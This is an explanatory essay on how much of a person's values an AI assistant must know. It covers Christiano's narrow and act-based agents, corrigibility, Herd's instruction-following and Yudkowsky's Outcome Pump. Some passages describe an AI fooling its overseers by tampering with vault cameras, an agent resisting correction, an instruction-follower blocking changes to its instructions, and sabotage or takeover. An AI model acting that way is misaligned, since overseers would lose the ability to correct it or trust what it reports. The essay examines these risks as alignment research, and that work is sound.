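# How much of a person's values an AI assistant must know in order to help them

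## What would it mean to know a person's values, or only their local preferences?

One question in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want, is how much an AI assistant has to know about the person it works for. A travel agent can book a decent flight for a stranger after learning their dates, their budget and that they dislike early mornings. Someone who manages a stranger's finances, house and medical care for years needs to know a good deal more, and it is hard to say how much would be enough.

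Researchers disagree about how much a capable AI assistant must know about a person's values. Some think it needs to know only the person's *local preferences*, meaning what they want from a particular task or choice, including the means they would accept. Others think that people who hand over long, open-ended work will get bad results unless the assistant has worked out their whole *value system*, meaning everything they care about and how they trade those things off, across all situations. The disagreement is partly about words, because writers have used "short-term" and "narrow" for several different things, sometimes in the same discussion.

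### An assistant that is trying to help

A *principal* is the person or group an assistant acts for. Lawyers use the word the same way. Iowa's act on powers of attorney, for example, defines an agent as a person with authority to act for a principal.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He has since called this property *intent alignment*, including in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where his stock example of the opposite was an AI working to fill the future with paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

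The important word in the definition is "trying". Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant who is doing her best. She can misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not know that H would mind, all without being misaligned. In his example, A goes to the store for apples because it believes H likes them, when H would really rather have oranges, and A still counts as aligned. In philosophers' terms, the definition requires A to aim at what H wants *de dicto* ("whatever H wants", under that description), but not necessarily *de re* (the thing H in fact wants, which is oranges). Christiano wrote that knowing more about H would make A a better assistant but would not make it more aligned.

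Intent alignment by itself therefore doesn't determine how much an assistant needs to know. A perfectly aligned assistant could still buy the wrong fruit every day. Christiano does expect it to decide whether to ask about the oranges by weighing how much the decision matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. He also allows that if an assistant cannot recognize H or communicate with H at all, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned.

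### Ways to write down what someone wants

People want some things for their own sake and other things for what they lead to. A parent who wants their child to be happy has a *terminal* preference. The same parent may also want a flat near a particular school, but that preference is *instrumental* and would probably vanish if the parent learned that the school was bad.

AI researchers often represent preferences with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes better. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes each available action *a*, multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by the probability that the action leads to it, adds up the products and picks the action with the largest sum:

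EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a traveller rates arriving on time by train at 8, arriving late at 0, and arriving on time by taxi, which costs more, at 7. If the train is on time nine days in ten, its expected rating is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, so it is a better choice than a taxi that is always on time. If the traveller instead rates arriving late at −5, the train's expected rating drops to 6.7 and the taxi is better. An assistant that knows only that the traveller likes punctuality and dislikes expense cannot choose between them. It also needs a rough idea of how much more the traveller would pay to avoid the risk of being late.

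A *reward function* does the same job by scoring each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation but not the reason for it. A secretary who has copied her predecessor's habits has a policy for managing the boss's diary but may not know what the boss is trying to achieve.

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2018) treated utility and reward functions as interchangeable for his purposes, provided they can depend on the whole history of events and not just the present state. This condition fits people fairly well, since most care whether the money in an account came from wages or theft.

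### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, a 2015 essay on the wiki Arbital, Christiano described two ends of a spectrum of how much an AI should learn about what someone wants.

In an ambitious version, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing the person's goals after their death, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. While the person is alive, it might spend months or years pursuing subgoals radically different from theirs, because it has concluded that those subgoals better achieve what the person really wants. In Shah's more formal description, the AI learns from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about and, by maximizing that function, does better for them than they could have done for themselves.

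At the narrow end, the AI learns the person's current subgoals and instrumental preferences. For example, it learns that they want to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fix a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors that the person would recognize as errors, but it does not do something very different to serve their deeper aims.

The ambitious version requires knowledge that the principal may not have either. Christiano's examples include how to balance one's own welfare against other people's, which kinds of creatures matter, population ethics (how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people) and technologies nobody has foreseen. He doubts that a unified "what I want" exists on some of these matters. That doubt matters for the idea of a *complete model*, a representation of someone's value system good enough to rank any outcomes,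 including unfamiliar and distant ones. In the comments under his own essay, Shah suggested getting around the doubt by ranking every possible sequence of actions, taking the best one, and finding a utility function under which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. One commenter replied that "best" was as obscure to him as "true", and Shah agreed that he was using the word normatively. The exchange leaves a complete model conceivable in theory but doesn't clarify how a person would produce the ranking.

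Shah also gave "narrow" a different meaning in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), where he defined narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to novel circumstances. The domain can range from very specific, such as working out what food someone likes, to very general, such as working out their life goals and helping with them in the short and long term. A system that behaves well on all possible inputs begins to look like ambitious value learning. A reader pointed out that this definition includes systems that merely copy human behaviour, which Christiano's excludes because they learn no goals. Shah said that he had stretched the term on purpose. He thought both definitions described the same thing, since an imitator good enough to be useful would have to learn people's instrumental goals.

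The two senses don't always coincide, though. A program that plans one woman's meals might know exactly why she won't eat meat, down to her convictions about animal minds. Its domain is narrow, but it has learned one of her terminal values. A personal assistant that handles her diary, taxes, travel and shopping might know what she is trying to get done in each without knowing why. Its domain is broad, but it knows only her instrumental goals. Christiano's sense is more useful for asking what an assistant must know, because it concerns the content of the knowledge, whereas Shah's concerns where the assistant can be relied on to behave well.

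### "Local" is a matter of degree

Christiano's essay *Act based agents*, also on Arbital, has an illustration of how hard it is to say where local preferences end. An *act-based agent* chooses each action by the principal's short-term preferences about that action and has no long-term goal of its own. Suppose such a machine is choosing a move in a game of chess. Its principal could have preferences at any of these levels:

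- about the move (castling looks best)
- about what the move leads to (the bishop should survive)
- about the result (winning)
- about what follows at once from the result (people should respect the research team)
- about distant consequences (a fulfilling life)

A person could also have preferences narrower than a preference for a move, such as preferences about particular steps in the thinking that produces it. Christiano admitted that many things change between narrow and broad preferences, and that he did not know which changes were important or at what scale learning stops being feasible.

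Knowing a higher rung is useful mainly when something goes wrong on a lower one. For example, castling is illegal when the opponent attacks a square the king has to cross. A helper who knows only that the player wants to castle is then stuck, but one who knows that the player wants to win can look for another move. The top rung, a fulfilling life, probably adds nothing in a tournament. But if the opponent is the player's eight-year-old daughter, winning in twelve moves may be the wrong thing to do, and the helper couldn't work that out from the player's preferences about bishops.

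### Six ways for a preference to be short

"Short-term" turned out to be harder to pin down than "narrow". In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) Christiano examined the assumption that humans can match whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future. In the comments below it he and Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the act-based approach, argued about whether an AI that respects short-term preferences could compete at all. Wei Dai complained that the phrase seemed to cover very narrow preferences when the topic was safety and much broader ones when the topic was competitiveness. Another commenter, riceissa, then listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean. In slightly plainer terms, with a family's move to a new city as the example:

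1. *Time.* How far ahead is the preference about, and how much does the near future count against the later one? Having the boxes packed by Friday is short. Living near a good secondary school in eight years is long.
2. *Acts or goals.* In the short sense, the assistant goes by the human's estimate of how good the next action is. In the long sense, it optimizes the future more freely towards some goal, such as "settle this family well".
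3. *Reflection.* The short version is what the parents would say today, the long version what they would say after a great deal of thought.
4. *Search.* A short search for houses misses interesting consequences that a long one would turn up.
5. *De dicto or de re.* This is the distinction from the apples and oranges. riceissa suspected that it might be the same as sense 2 or sense 3.
6. *Understanding or evaluation.* A plan is short in this sense if the parents can grasp the reasons for it unaided. It is long if they can only check those reasons by some procedure, with other AI assistants helping.

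Christiano accepted senses 1 and 2 as what he meant by "short", and said the word implied nothing about the other four. He thought sense 4 only described how good the AI is at optimizing. On sense 3 he was firmly at the long end, because by "preferences" he usually means *preferences-on-reflection*, roughly what a person would want after thinking it over under good conditions. He also conceded that he had caused some of the confusion by writing "narrow" in *Act based agents* where he would now write "short-term".

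Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, questioned sense 1 by asking whether an AI that considers only preferences about the near future would conclude that people want candy and junk food, since they like the taste and hold back only because of longer-term concerns. Christiano answered that he hadn't meant this. He had taken senses 1 and 2 to be basically equivalent, because people's preferences about the near future usually depend on later consequences. Someone on a diet, for example, has a short-term preference for not eating the candy. For the same reason, Christiano said, "start a car company" was a poor example of a short-term preference. A better one was to make money and make sure that the principal stays in control of the company and its profits.

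This reply changes the dispute by treating local preferences as already accounting for the long run, because the principal considered it when forming them. The assistant can then act on those preferences without knowing the reasons behind them, just as a dieter's friend can hide the biscuits without knowing about the cholesterol test. It is harder to say whether the assistant can still do this when it has to fill in preferences the principal never formed.

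### Scope and feedback

How much an assistant knows about a person's values is separate from how often it hears back from them. A butler who has served a household for thirty years knows nearly everything about it and gets corrections daily. An executor who was the dead woman's closest friend may know her values just as well, but will never hear from her again. A florist taking an order by phone knows one small thing about the customer and can check it immediately. A florist filling an online order for "something cheerful" knows about as little and cannot ask.

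Frequent feedback can make up for limited knowledge. Instrumental preferences also change with circumstances, so an assistant that learned them once and then worked alone for decades would end up serving plans the principal had dropped. The *task horizon*, the time or number of steps the assistant acts before the principal next reviews the work, is therefore important.

### Three tasks

The simplest task, which comes from Christiano, is booking a meeting for Tuesday. The assistant has to find an hour that suits the principal and two colleagues. There are perhaps half a dozen free slots, the principal sees the invitation within minutes, and moving the meeting requires only a short apology.

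Planning a family's move to another city is a bigger task. One parent has accepted a job there, and the assistant has several months to shortlist neighbourhoods and schools, time the sale of the old house, hire movers and keep to a budget. The family checks in every week or two. They can reject anything on a shortlist, but they can't object when the assistant leaves out a house they never heard of. The assistant is also working for a group whose members don't all want the same things.

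The longest task is to manage someone's affairs for ten years. The assistant pays the bills, invests the savings, maintains the house and arranges care, and the principal reviews the work rarely or, after a stroke, not at all. People already grant each other this authority through a power of attorney, which in Iowa stays in force when the principal becomes incapacitated unless the document provides otherwise. The Washington State Legislature requires the agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations "to the extent actually known by the agent" and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest, always within the authority granted. Linda Whitton (2013), a law professor and the reporter for the uniform act on which states model such statutes, classes this among an agent's mandatory duties. So the law does not require complete knowledge, even for a decade's work. However, a human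 agent is often a spouse or grown child who has known the principal for decades, so statutes don't need to require that familiarity.

### The question

Suppose an assistant is already trying to do what its principal wants, on a task with a given horizon and a given *open-endedness*, meaning how many different outcomes and means the instruction lets it choose among. How much of the principal's value system must the assistant know to make choices the principal would judge close to the best available?

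An assistant helping the family move might need to know only their local preferences: their budget, the longest commute they would accept, the number of bedrooms they want, and what the parents say about each shortlist. It might also need a rough background picture, such as that the family often visits the ailing grandmother, that they fear debt, and that the daughter loves her swimming club. This still wouldn't let it rank distant or unfamiliar outcomes for them. At the most demanding, it might need a complete model of the family's values. It could then work out the bedrooms and budget for itself, and also say how the family would weigh the grandmother's last years against the daughter's schooling, in a city where none of them has lived.

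## Why might local preferences be enough?

Most of the case that local preferences are enough comes from Christiano. His argument in essays written between 2015 and 2017 depends on an assistant that asks when it is unsure, while his 2021 version depends on AI keeping people safe until they can settle the hard questions themselves. Other writers have since restated parts of the case as an argument for AI that follows instructions.

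### Three kinds of act-based agent

Christiano had three designs in mind when he wrote about act-based agents. An *approval-directed agent* takes the action its user would most approve of. An *imitation learner* takes the action the user would tell it to take. A *narrow value learner* takes the action that best fits the subgoals it has learned.

Suppose the assistant handling the family's move receives a low offer on their old house. An approval-directed assistant drafts several replies, predicts how highly the parents would rate each one, and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. An imitator predicts the reply they would dictate. A narrow value learner has learned that they want to sell by August and dread paying two mortgages, and it looks for a reply that serves those aims. Usually all of them would send the same counter-offer. But if the best reply is one the parents would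 never have thought of, such as taking the low price in exchange for staying in the house until the school year ends, the imitator wouldn't suggest it, while the others might.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defined the approval-directed rule as choosing the action *a* that maximizes V(a), where V(a) is how good the human operator would consider *a* to be, upon reflection. An agent following this rule doesn't have to score outcomes itself, as an expected-utility maximizer does. The choice still depends on the operator's values, because a person judging an action considers its consequences, but the agent only has to predict that judgment. Similarly, a junior lawyer can learn which clauses the senior partner will strike out long before she learns why.

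### Why a rough picture of people might do

In the Arbital essay *Act based agents*, Christiano pointed out that an AI needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that the user doesn't want to be killed. The user wouldn't approve of being killed, do it themselves, or find it useful for any of their current purposes, so all three designs rule it out. More ambitiously, he claimed that a model of someone's preferences that is wrong but close to correct will still lead the agent to ask the user what to do and not to manipulate them, and that the user's answers will then improve the model. He pictured the correct interpretation as lying in a massive crater of good-enough ones, all of which eventually lead to the same place.

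Some made-up numbers show why this could work. Suppose the parents would rate the right house at 10, the wrong house at −40, and getting the right house after answering a question at 9, since questions are a small nuisance. Either house A or house B is right, and the assistant thinks it is A with probability *p*. Buying A without asking then has an expected rating of 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40, which is better than 9 only if *p* is above 0.98. By the same calculation, buying B is better than asking only if *p* is below 0.02. Assistants with very different beliefs about this family would therefore all ask, though one that was wrongly 99% sure would buy the wrong house. So the assistant can know little about the family's taste in houses, provided it knows how little it knows and that buying the wrong house would be much worse than asking a question.

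In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano extended the argument. He called an AI *corrigible* if it helps people find and fix mistakes in how they built it, keeps them informed about what it is doing and leaves them in control. He wrote that an AI doesn't need an accurate model of someone's preferences to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. An act-based agent turns off because its overseer prefers that it does.

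He contrasted this with an agent that has its own version of the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. Even a small error in that version gives the agent a reason to resist the overseer, which makes them adversaries. If the agent designs other AI systems, it will tend to build the same error into them. A corrigible agent knows that the overseer would like its approximation of their values to improve, even while that approximation is poor. On this view, acting on an attempt to learn someone's whole value system is riskier than learning less, because the result has to be nearly perfect.

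The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since made a similar argument. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he agrees that even minor flaws are a problem in systems that optimize extremely hard for long-term goals of their own, but says that nobody needs to build such systems. He aims instead for, roughly, AI that follows instructions in safe ways, which he thinks leaves much more room for error. He adds in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that the typical ways for an AI to go rogue, such as sabotage or an attempted takeover, are "flagrantly contrary to most reasonable instructions."

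Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Christiano credits with introducing corrigibility to AI, objected that these predictions look easy only because humans are making them about humans. Christiano replied that recognizing a deception is objectively easier than inventing one, so an AI clever enough to mislead its overseer should be able to predict that the overseer would object. He also expected smarter agents to be better at these predictions. But he said his argument mostly applied to situations like those the AI had met in training, and he set aside whether the learned predictor would be reliable elsewhere.

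One reader of *Corrigibility* noted that an agent which searches many outcomes for the best one tends to find outcomes it has overvalued, especially where it is very uncertain, and suggested using pessimistic estimates there. Predicted approval has the same problem, because it is likely to be least accurate for the strange plans that a powerful search finds. The robustness argument is therefore convincing about murder and lies, which every model of people covers, but weaker about harmful acts nobody has thought of yet.

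### From narrow help to large results

An assistant that avoids disasters and asks questions still has to be useful. Christiano raised this problem himself in his Arbital essay on ambitious and narrow value learning. A sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use them. He admitted it wasn't clear that anything short of the maximally ambitious approach would let people use such plans. He then gave three reasons to think that narrow learning can do more than it seems to.

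His first reason was that some instrumental goals are useful for almost anything people want, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and influence, and understanding the world and their own wishes better. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals and keep up in ordinary competition, while the resources it gained stayed under human control. For example, someone managing a woman's finances can pay down her debts without knowing whether she will leave her money to her nephew or a charity.

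The AI would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", but Christiano thought it could learn one without resolving questions on which people's intuitions conflict, and could keep asking as circumstances changed. The concept is still demanding, since the woman does not meaningfully control her money if she signs every paper the assistant gives her without understanding any of them.

The second route is to help people deliberate. An AI may know someone well enough to do this even if it can't infer their views about the distant future. If a father comparing two cities forgets the cost of childcare, he has made a mistake by his own standards, and an assistant can tell him so without knowing what he values most in life. Christiano suggested combining this kind of correction with plenty of time, a large community of advisers and automated tools. An AI could then treat an outcome as valuable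 to the extent that the person would judge it valuable after such deliberation.

Christiano called the last route *bootstrapping*. People working with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so help with their short-term goals could be all they need. The parents might ask for a map of commuting times, then for the schools in that area, then for what the teachers at one school say about it. They would end up with a plan they could not have made alone, even though the assistant only answered each request as it came. Whether a series of good steps adds up to a good plan is a separate problem, and it matters to anyone who trains AI by having people approve one step at a time.

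Christiano concluded that effective narrow value learning would make the control problem much simpler, even for superintelligent systems, but he wrote that researchers didn't understand the relationship very well. None of the three routes is supported by a proof or an experiment, but they do show that an AI can have very large effects on the world while knowing only fairly ordinary things about the people it works for.

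### Leaving distant questions to later people

Christiano returned to the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI searches through sequences of actions and predicts what the cameras would show after each, and people judge which predicted footage looks best. Some sequences produce good footage because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI must have represented the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the footage, so Christiano and his coauthors looked for a way to train it to answer honestly when asked whether the diamond is still there.

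*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* focuses mainly on *narrow* questions, which people already understand and which have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what happened. An appendix explains why honest answers to these might be enough for deploying powerful AI safely. People are in roughly the position of the diamond that the AI guards in the report's main example. As long as AI systems keep them safe and give them room to become wiser, they can work out later what they want. The AI doesn't have to be right about borderline cases either, since if it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

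Another appendix describes how to turn this idea into a utility function:

1. A person today judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours. With the AI's honest answers, she compares the people she might be tomorrow. If one of them missed a meal and another was fed, she will probably prefer to be the second.
2. She picks the one she would most like to hand her decisions to. Normally this is a near-future version of herself, but she can choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks that another person is wiser.
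3. That delegate picks a further delegate in the same way, and so on for a long time. Most of these people don't exist yet, so the AI predicts their choices.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

If H₀ is the person today and uₜ is the local judgment of the delegate at step *t*, the procedure in a simple world without chance is:

Hₜ₊₁ = the available person *h* with the highest uₜ(h)

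chosen action = the action *a* that the last delegate rates highest

Only the last delegate needs opinions about the far future, and the hope is that the delegates will have grown wise enough by then to have good ones. If outcomes depend partly on chance, each delegate would have to choose among probability distributions over people. This raises questions about how to combine the delegates' judgments, which the paper leaves open.

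Christiano and colleagues argue that the AI would need to know almost nothing about what future people will want, even though predicting the opinions of someone at the end of such a chain sounds harder than learning what a living person values. The AI can predict that future people will be unhappy if they have lost all power. It can therefore keep people safe, acquire influence useful for many purposes, and wait for instructions. An AI seeking power for itself would need to reason about long-term influence in much the same way. So the AI never needs to have a complete model of human values, even though the definition of what it should do includes one.

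The definition isn't meant to be fully precise, or even necessarily desirable. It assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans, and that people will accept AI systems that mostly do the basics until humans decide what is good. It also assumes that both the AI and the people in the chain can reason sensibly about their situation.

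Errors could build up along the chain. The authors reply that ordinary life has the same weakness, because people's choices today affect who they will be when they choose tomorrow. The comparison is fair, but AI could make the weakness worse. Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he was scared of what happens to human deliberation when machines do much of the thinking. A society that had gone down a bad path would be happy with the result, and no one outside it could tell it to try again.

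Manipulation is a more specific danger. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advert, and five years later they decide to devote themselves to making paperclips. Nothing in any 24-hour period looks wrong. Narrow questions wouldn't reveal the cause, since the person has no concept of how the advert worked. The report proposes that the AI consider many versions of the person who watched different adverts, when all the adverts seemed equally fine beforehand. Nearly all of these versions would reject the paperclips, so the AI should distrust the one that doesn't.

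The paper also describes a case in which this goes wrong. Suppose that people slowly lose their minds in most atmospheres and stay sane only in the one they evolved to breathe. The sane version would then be outnumbered, and a simple majority would favour madness. The paper proposes giving extra weight to conditions like those in which people have lived before. An AI that follows this rule has to know something about what keeps human judgment healthy, which goes well beyond knowing that people like to eat and don't want to be shot.

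### Only as much foresight as the user

Christiano wrote that a fundamental drawback of act-based agents is that they have only as much foresight as their users. He thought this was partly why they were robust, but it also means they act wisely only if their users are wise. He hoped users could keep up by consulting other AI assistants or delegating to people they trust, and that it would be fine for a person to spend days evaluating a decision an AI makes in seconds. But if people couldn't understand how an action served their goals, the agent wouldn't take it. He intended the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was when he wrote.

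Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a human brain, returned to the problem in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). If an AI is inventing futuristic nanotechnology, it will consider plans in terms its supervisor has never heard of. Predicting what the supervisor would say about such a plan doesn't help, because the supervisor wouldn't understand it. Byrnes also points out that the AI might have to evaluate plans billions or trillions of times, far too often for a human to do it. It would need a learned substitute for the supervisor, which could come to differ from the real person. He rejects the training methods that Christiano proposed for these problems, but he thinks the basic idea may be worth saving, though he says he doesn't yet know how.

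The vault proposal loosens the limit on foresight, because people only have to understand what happens to them as a result of the AI's plan, not the plan itself. A patient can likewise tell whether an operation cured the pain without understanding the surgery. But people then depend entirely on honest answers, and at the time of the report, Christiano and colleagues knew of a counterexample to every method they had considered for getting such answers. They could have avoided this difficulty by ruling out AI that acts on plans people can't understand, but they worried that such AI would be very effective and that somebody would build it anyway. Wei Dai has pressed Christiano on, among other things, whether more cautious assistants could compete with it.

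### Following instructions

Other writers focus on following instructions rather than predicting approval. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says he believes people can build AIs that follow the words and intent of instructions and report faithfully on what they do, but he doesn't defend the claim there. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, gives a longer argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) In Herd's proposal, the AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than what its principal wants, and checks before doing anything consequential.

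Herd compares the assistant to a good employee. When her boss tells her to increase sales of one model, she doesn't do it by taking customers from another. When he tells her to set up a European division, she shows him possible plans before committing any money. Even if she is certain that he secretly wants a holiday, she asks before clearing his diary for a month. She can do all this without a theory of what makes his life go well, but she does know that he cares about total sales, likes to choose between plans himself and would resent a surprise holiday. Working out what someone means by an instruction takes some knowledge of what they want, and more when the instruction is vague.

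Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, and he relied on questions and reviews to catch the rest. He also relied on AI taking months or years to go from roughly human to superhuman ability, which would give people time to notice mistakes. A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he considered instruction-following more likely to be tried and harder to get right than he had before. One difficulty is that an AI whose only goal is to follow its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. Herd suggests giving the AI standing orders to put accepting future commands, and shutting down on request, above its current task. These orders are short and would be the same for nearly every principal, which fits the claim that the most important preferences are easy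 to learn.

Herd sees instruction-following as a stepping stone to AI aligned with human values, and doesn't think it will be enough forever. One reader of *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* asked whether the principal could tell an instruction-following AI to "Take autonomous action to do the right thing" and then leave it alone. To obey, the AI would need to know what the right thing was, and it would have to answer every question that instruction-following was supposed to leave to people.

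### What the case depends on

The strongest parts of the case depend on the assistant having somebody to ask. It does when it books a meeting for Tuesday. It mostly does for the family's move, although the parents can't correct it about a house it never showed them, and it won't ask about that house unless it realizes the house might matter to them. For the woman who has had a stroke, it may have nobody to ask. Herd says he has no good solution for what an AI should do when its principal is missing or dead. The vault proposal lets the woman hand her decisions to someone else, such as her daughter, much as a power of attorney does. But if the daughter doesn't know what her mother would have wanted, the assistant can't find out by asking her.

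The case also assumes that difficult decisions can wait, which is true of many but not all. An assistant that builds up savings and keeps the house in good repair leaves its principal free to decide later how to use them, and humanity can probably put off most questions about the far future for a long time. But some choices between things people value for their own sake must be made by a certain time. For example, if a family moves this spring, the daughter can start at a good school, but the grandmother will spend what may be her last year alone. If they wait, the daughter loses her place. The assistant can't keep both options open until the family is wiser.

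## Why might an assistant need the whole value system?

To help a family choose between a grandmother's last year and a daughter's school place, an assistant needs some idea of how much each matters to them. Critics of the local view think a capable assistant will face choices like this constantly, often without noticing. Some argue that any instruction leaves out values that may turn out to matter. Wei Dai has argued that an assistant can't tell what money, land or influence is worth without knowing roughly what its principal would use it for. He has also argued that an assistant that sticks to short-term preferences will lose to AI systems that plan for the long run. These arguments need separate answers because they don't all require the assistant to know the same amount about a person's values.

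### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a particular outcome occurs. If the owner asks for heads and tosses a coin, time resets until the coin lands heads, so the owner only ever sees heads. The pump can't break the laws of physics, and it has a mechanical failure if someone asks for something too unlikely.

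The owner can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset, using a setting called the future function. Suppose outcome *o* would normally happen with probability P(o), and the pump resets time after it with probability r(o). The probability that the owner ends up with *o* is then proportional to:

P(o) × (1 − r(o))

In the essay's example, the chance of a reset is 99% after heads and 1% after tails, so a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to end up tails as heads.

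In the story, the owner's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the owner is in a wheelchair and can't go in to fetch her. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and can match patterns. The owner holds up a photograph so that the pump can identify her body, and sets the future function so that a reset becomes less likely the further her body gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. Pressing the pump's emergency regret button would make a reset almost certain, but a burning beam crushes the owner before anyone presses it.

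Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters would carry her 30 metres from the building one time in 100, and a gas explosion would throw her 100 metres one time in 10,000. Because the owner asked only for distance, the future function might make the pump 1,000 times as likely to keep the 100-metre outcome as the 30-metre one. The explosion would then be ten times as likely as the rescue.

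If the owner tries again and rules out any future in which the building's materials scatter too widely, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The owner could then forbid crumbling the walls until the building has no boundary, or waiting until the fire is out and someone carries away the body. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic by typing in one sum after another. People reject a plan to blow up the building because they foresee that their mother would die, not because they keep a rule against blowing up buildings that contain their mothers. The owner of the pump is trying to write down every such judgment in advance.

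The owner wants her to be not just alive but healthy, unafraid and in touch with the people she knows. It would be better for a purple monster to carry her out than for her to burn, but better still for a firefighter to do it. The owner would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. That might change if the stranger were a convicted murderer, or if she had only eighteen months to live anyway. The choice between two ways of getting her out could depend on any of these judgments.

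Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." People can't predict which of their values they will need for judging how a genie grants a wish, especially when the wish covers more time or more of the world than a single rescue. A genie would be safe if it judged everything as its owner does, but then the owner wouldn't need to make a wish.

### What the essay claims about AI

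In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay. He objected that people were citing it as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, had expected superintelligent AI to find human values very hard to understand or predict. He said they had not expected this and that he hadn't argued it in the essay, since the pump isn't an AI. The essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of their shortest complete description. He thinks this complexity matters for what people would have to get a superintelligence to *want*, not for what it could work out about human values.

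The reading Yudkowsky objected to was common enough for Matthew Barnett to caricature it the year before, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). In the caricature, people outside MIRI say that the essay made common sense look very hard for an AI to learn, that language models turned out to have it, and that such models are "safe-ish genies". Barnett himself thought that a reliable and readable way to rate any state of the world would remove much of the difficulty of specifying complicated values, and that language models had brought this closer. Yudkowsky answered that what has to go into the AI would be just as complicated even with a perfect rating device, and that nobody knows how to make an AI aim at it. Whether an AI that knows people's values also holds them is a separate problem.

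Read with the note, the essay supports a more limited conclusion about how much an assistant must know than its most famous line suggests. The owner had to put everything into the future function because nothing else affected what the pump did. An assistant trying to do what its principal wants can instead judge plans as they come up. It needs to know enough to reject the explosion when it thinks of it, which is easier than listing every bad plan beforehand.

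An assistant may still need to know a lot about a person's values, even if each task involves only a few of them. A translator might need only a few hundred words for any one letter, but she has to know far more because she can't tell which ones she'll need until the letter arrives. On Yudkowsky's argument, an assistant is in the same position with a person's values. The translator can look up words she doesn't know, however, and an assistant that can ask its principal can do something similar, provided it can tell when a task involves a value it doesn't know.

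### No common sense and no limits

The Outcome Pump is dangerous partly because it shares no background with its owner. Yudkowsky notes that a passer-by asked to get someone's mother out of a fire might help or might pretend not to hear, but wouldn't even think of blowing up the building. The request seems safe to the person making it because people rarely think of plans they would find appalling. Yudkowsky's example is a group of early biologists who predicted that selection for small populations would make animals restrain their breeding. When researchers ran such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, which the biologists hadn't considered because they looked only at solutions they would have used themselves.

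An assistant with a decent general understanding of people would already know most of what the owner left out. It would know that "get my mother out" means getting her out alive, preferably unhurt, and without harming the neighbours. It would not know how this principal differs from other people.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that mistakes about these leftovers might not matter much, because the preferences that are hardest to guess tend to be the least important. Suppose someone wishes for a long life, and the genie has to choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. The genie may well choose wrong, but the person would be only slightly disappointed. They would mind a great deal if the genie turned them into a fungal colony, but the genie could easily avoid that mistake.

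This holds for close calls but fails when a preference is both strong and unusual. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, even to save their lives, and an assistant that knew only what most people want would confidently agree to one on their behalf. A single question would reveal the preference, but the assistant has to know there is something to ask about.

The pump will also use any means that physics allows. Yudkowsky points out that a nuclear weapon would move the mother further than a gas explosion, and that a more powerful genie could throw her out of the Solar System. He exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from his warning. People can leave more unsaid with a less powerful helper, such as a florist, because the helper can cause fewer disasters.

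Yudkowsky's later work looked for ways to put such limits on a powerful AI deliberately. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a system that does tasks limited in space, time and effort, and that can question its users before and during the work. If the users choose a valuable enough task, finding an adequately safe way to do it "might be simpler than identifying all of human value." Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists some of what this would take: low impact (disturbing little beyond the task), mild optimization (not searching as hard as possible for the highest score) and conservatism (staying close to familiar ways of doing things). One variety, the "behaviorist genie", would know a great deal about the material world but barely model human minds, so it would have almost no model of anyone's values.

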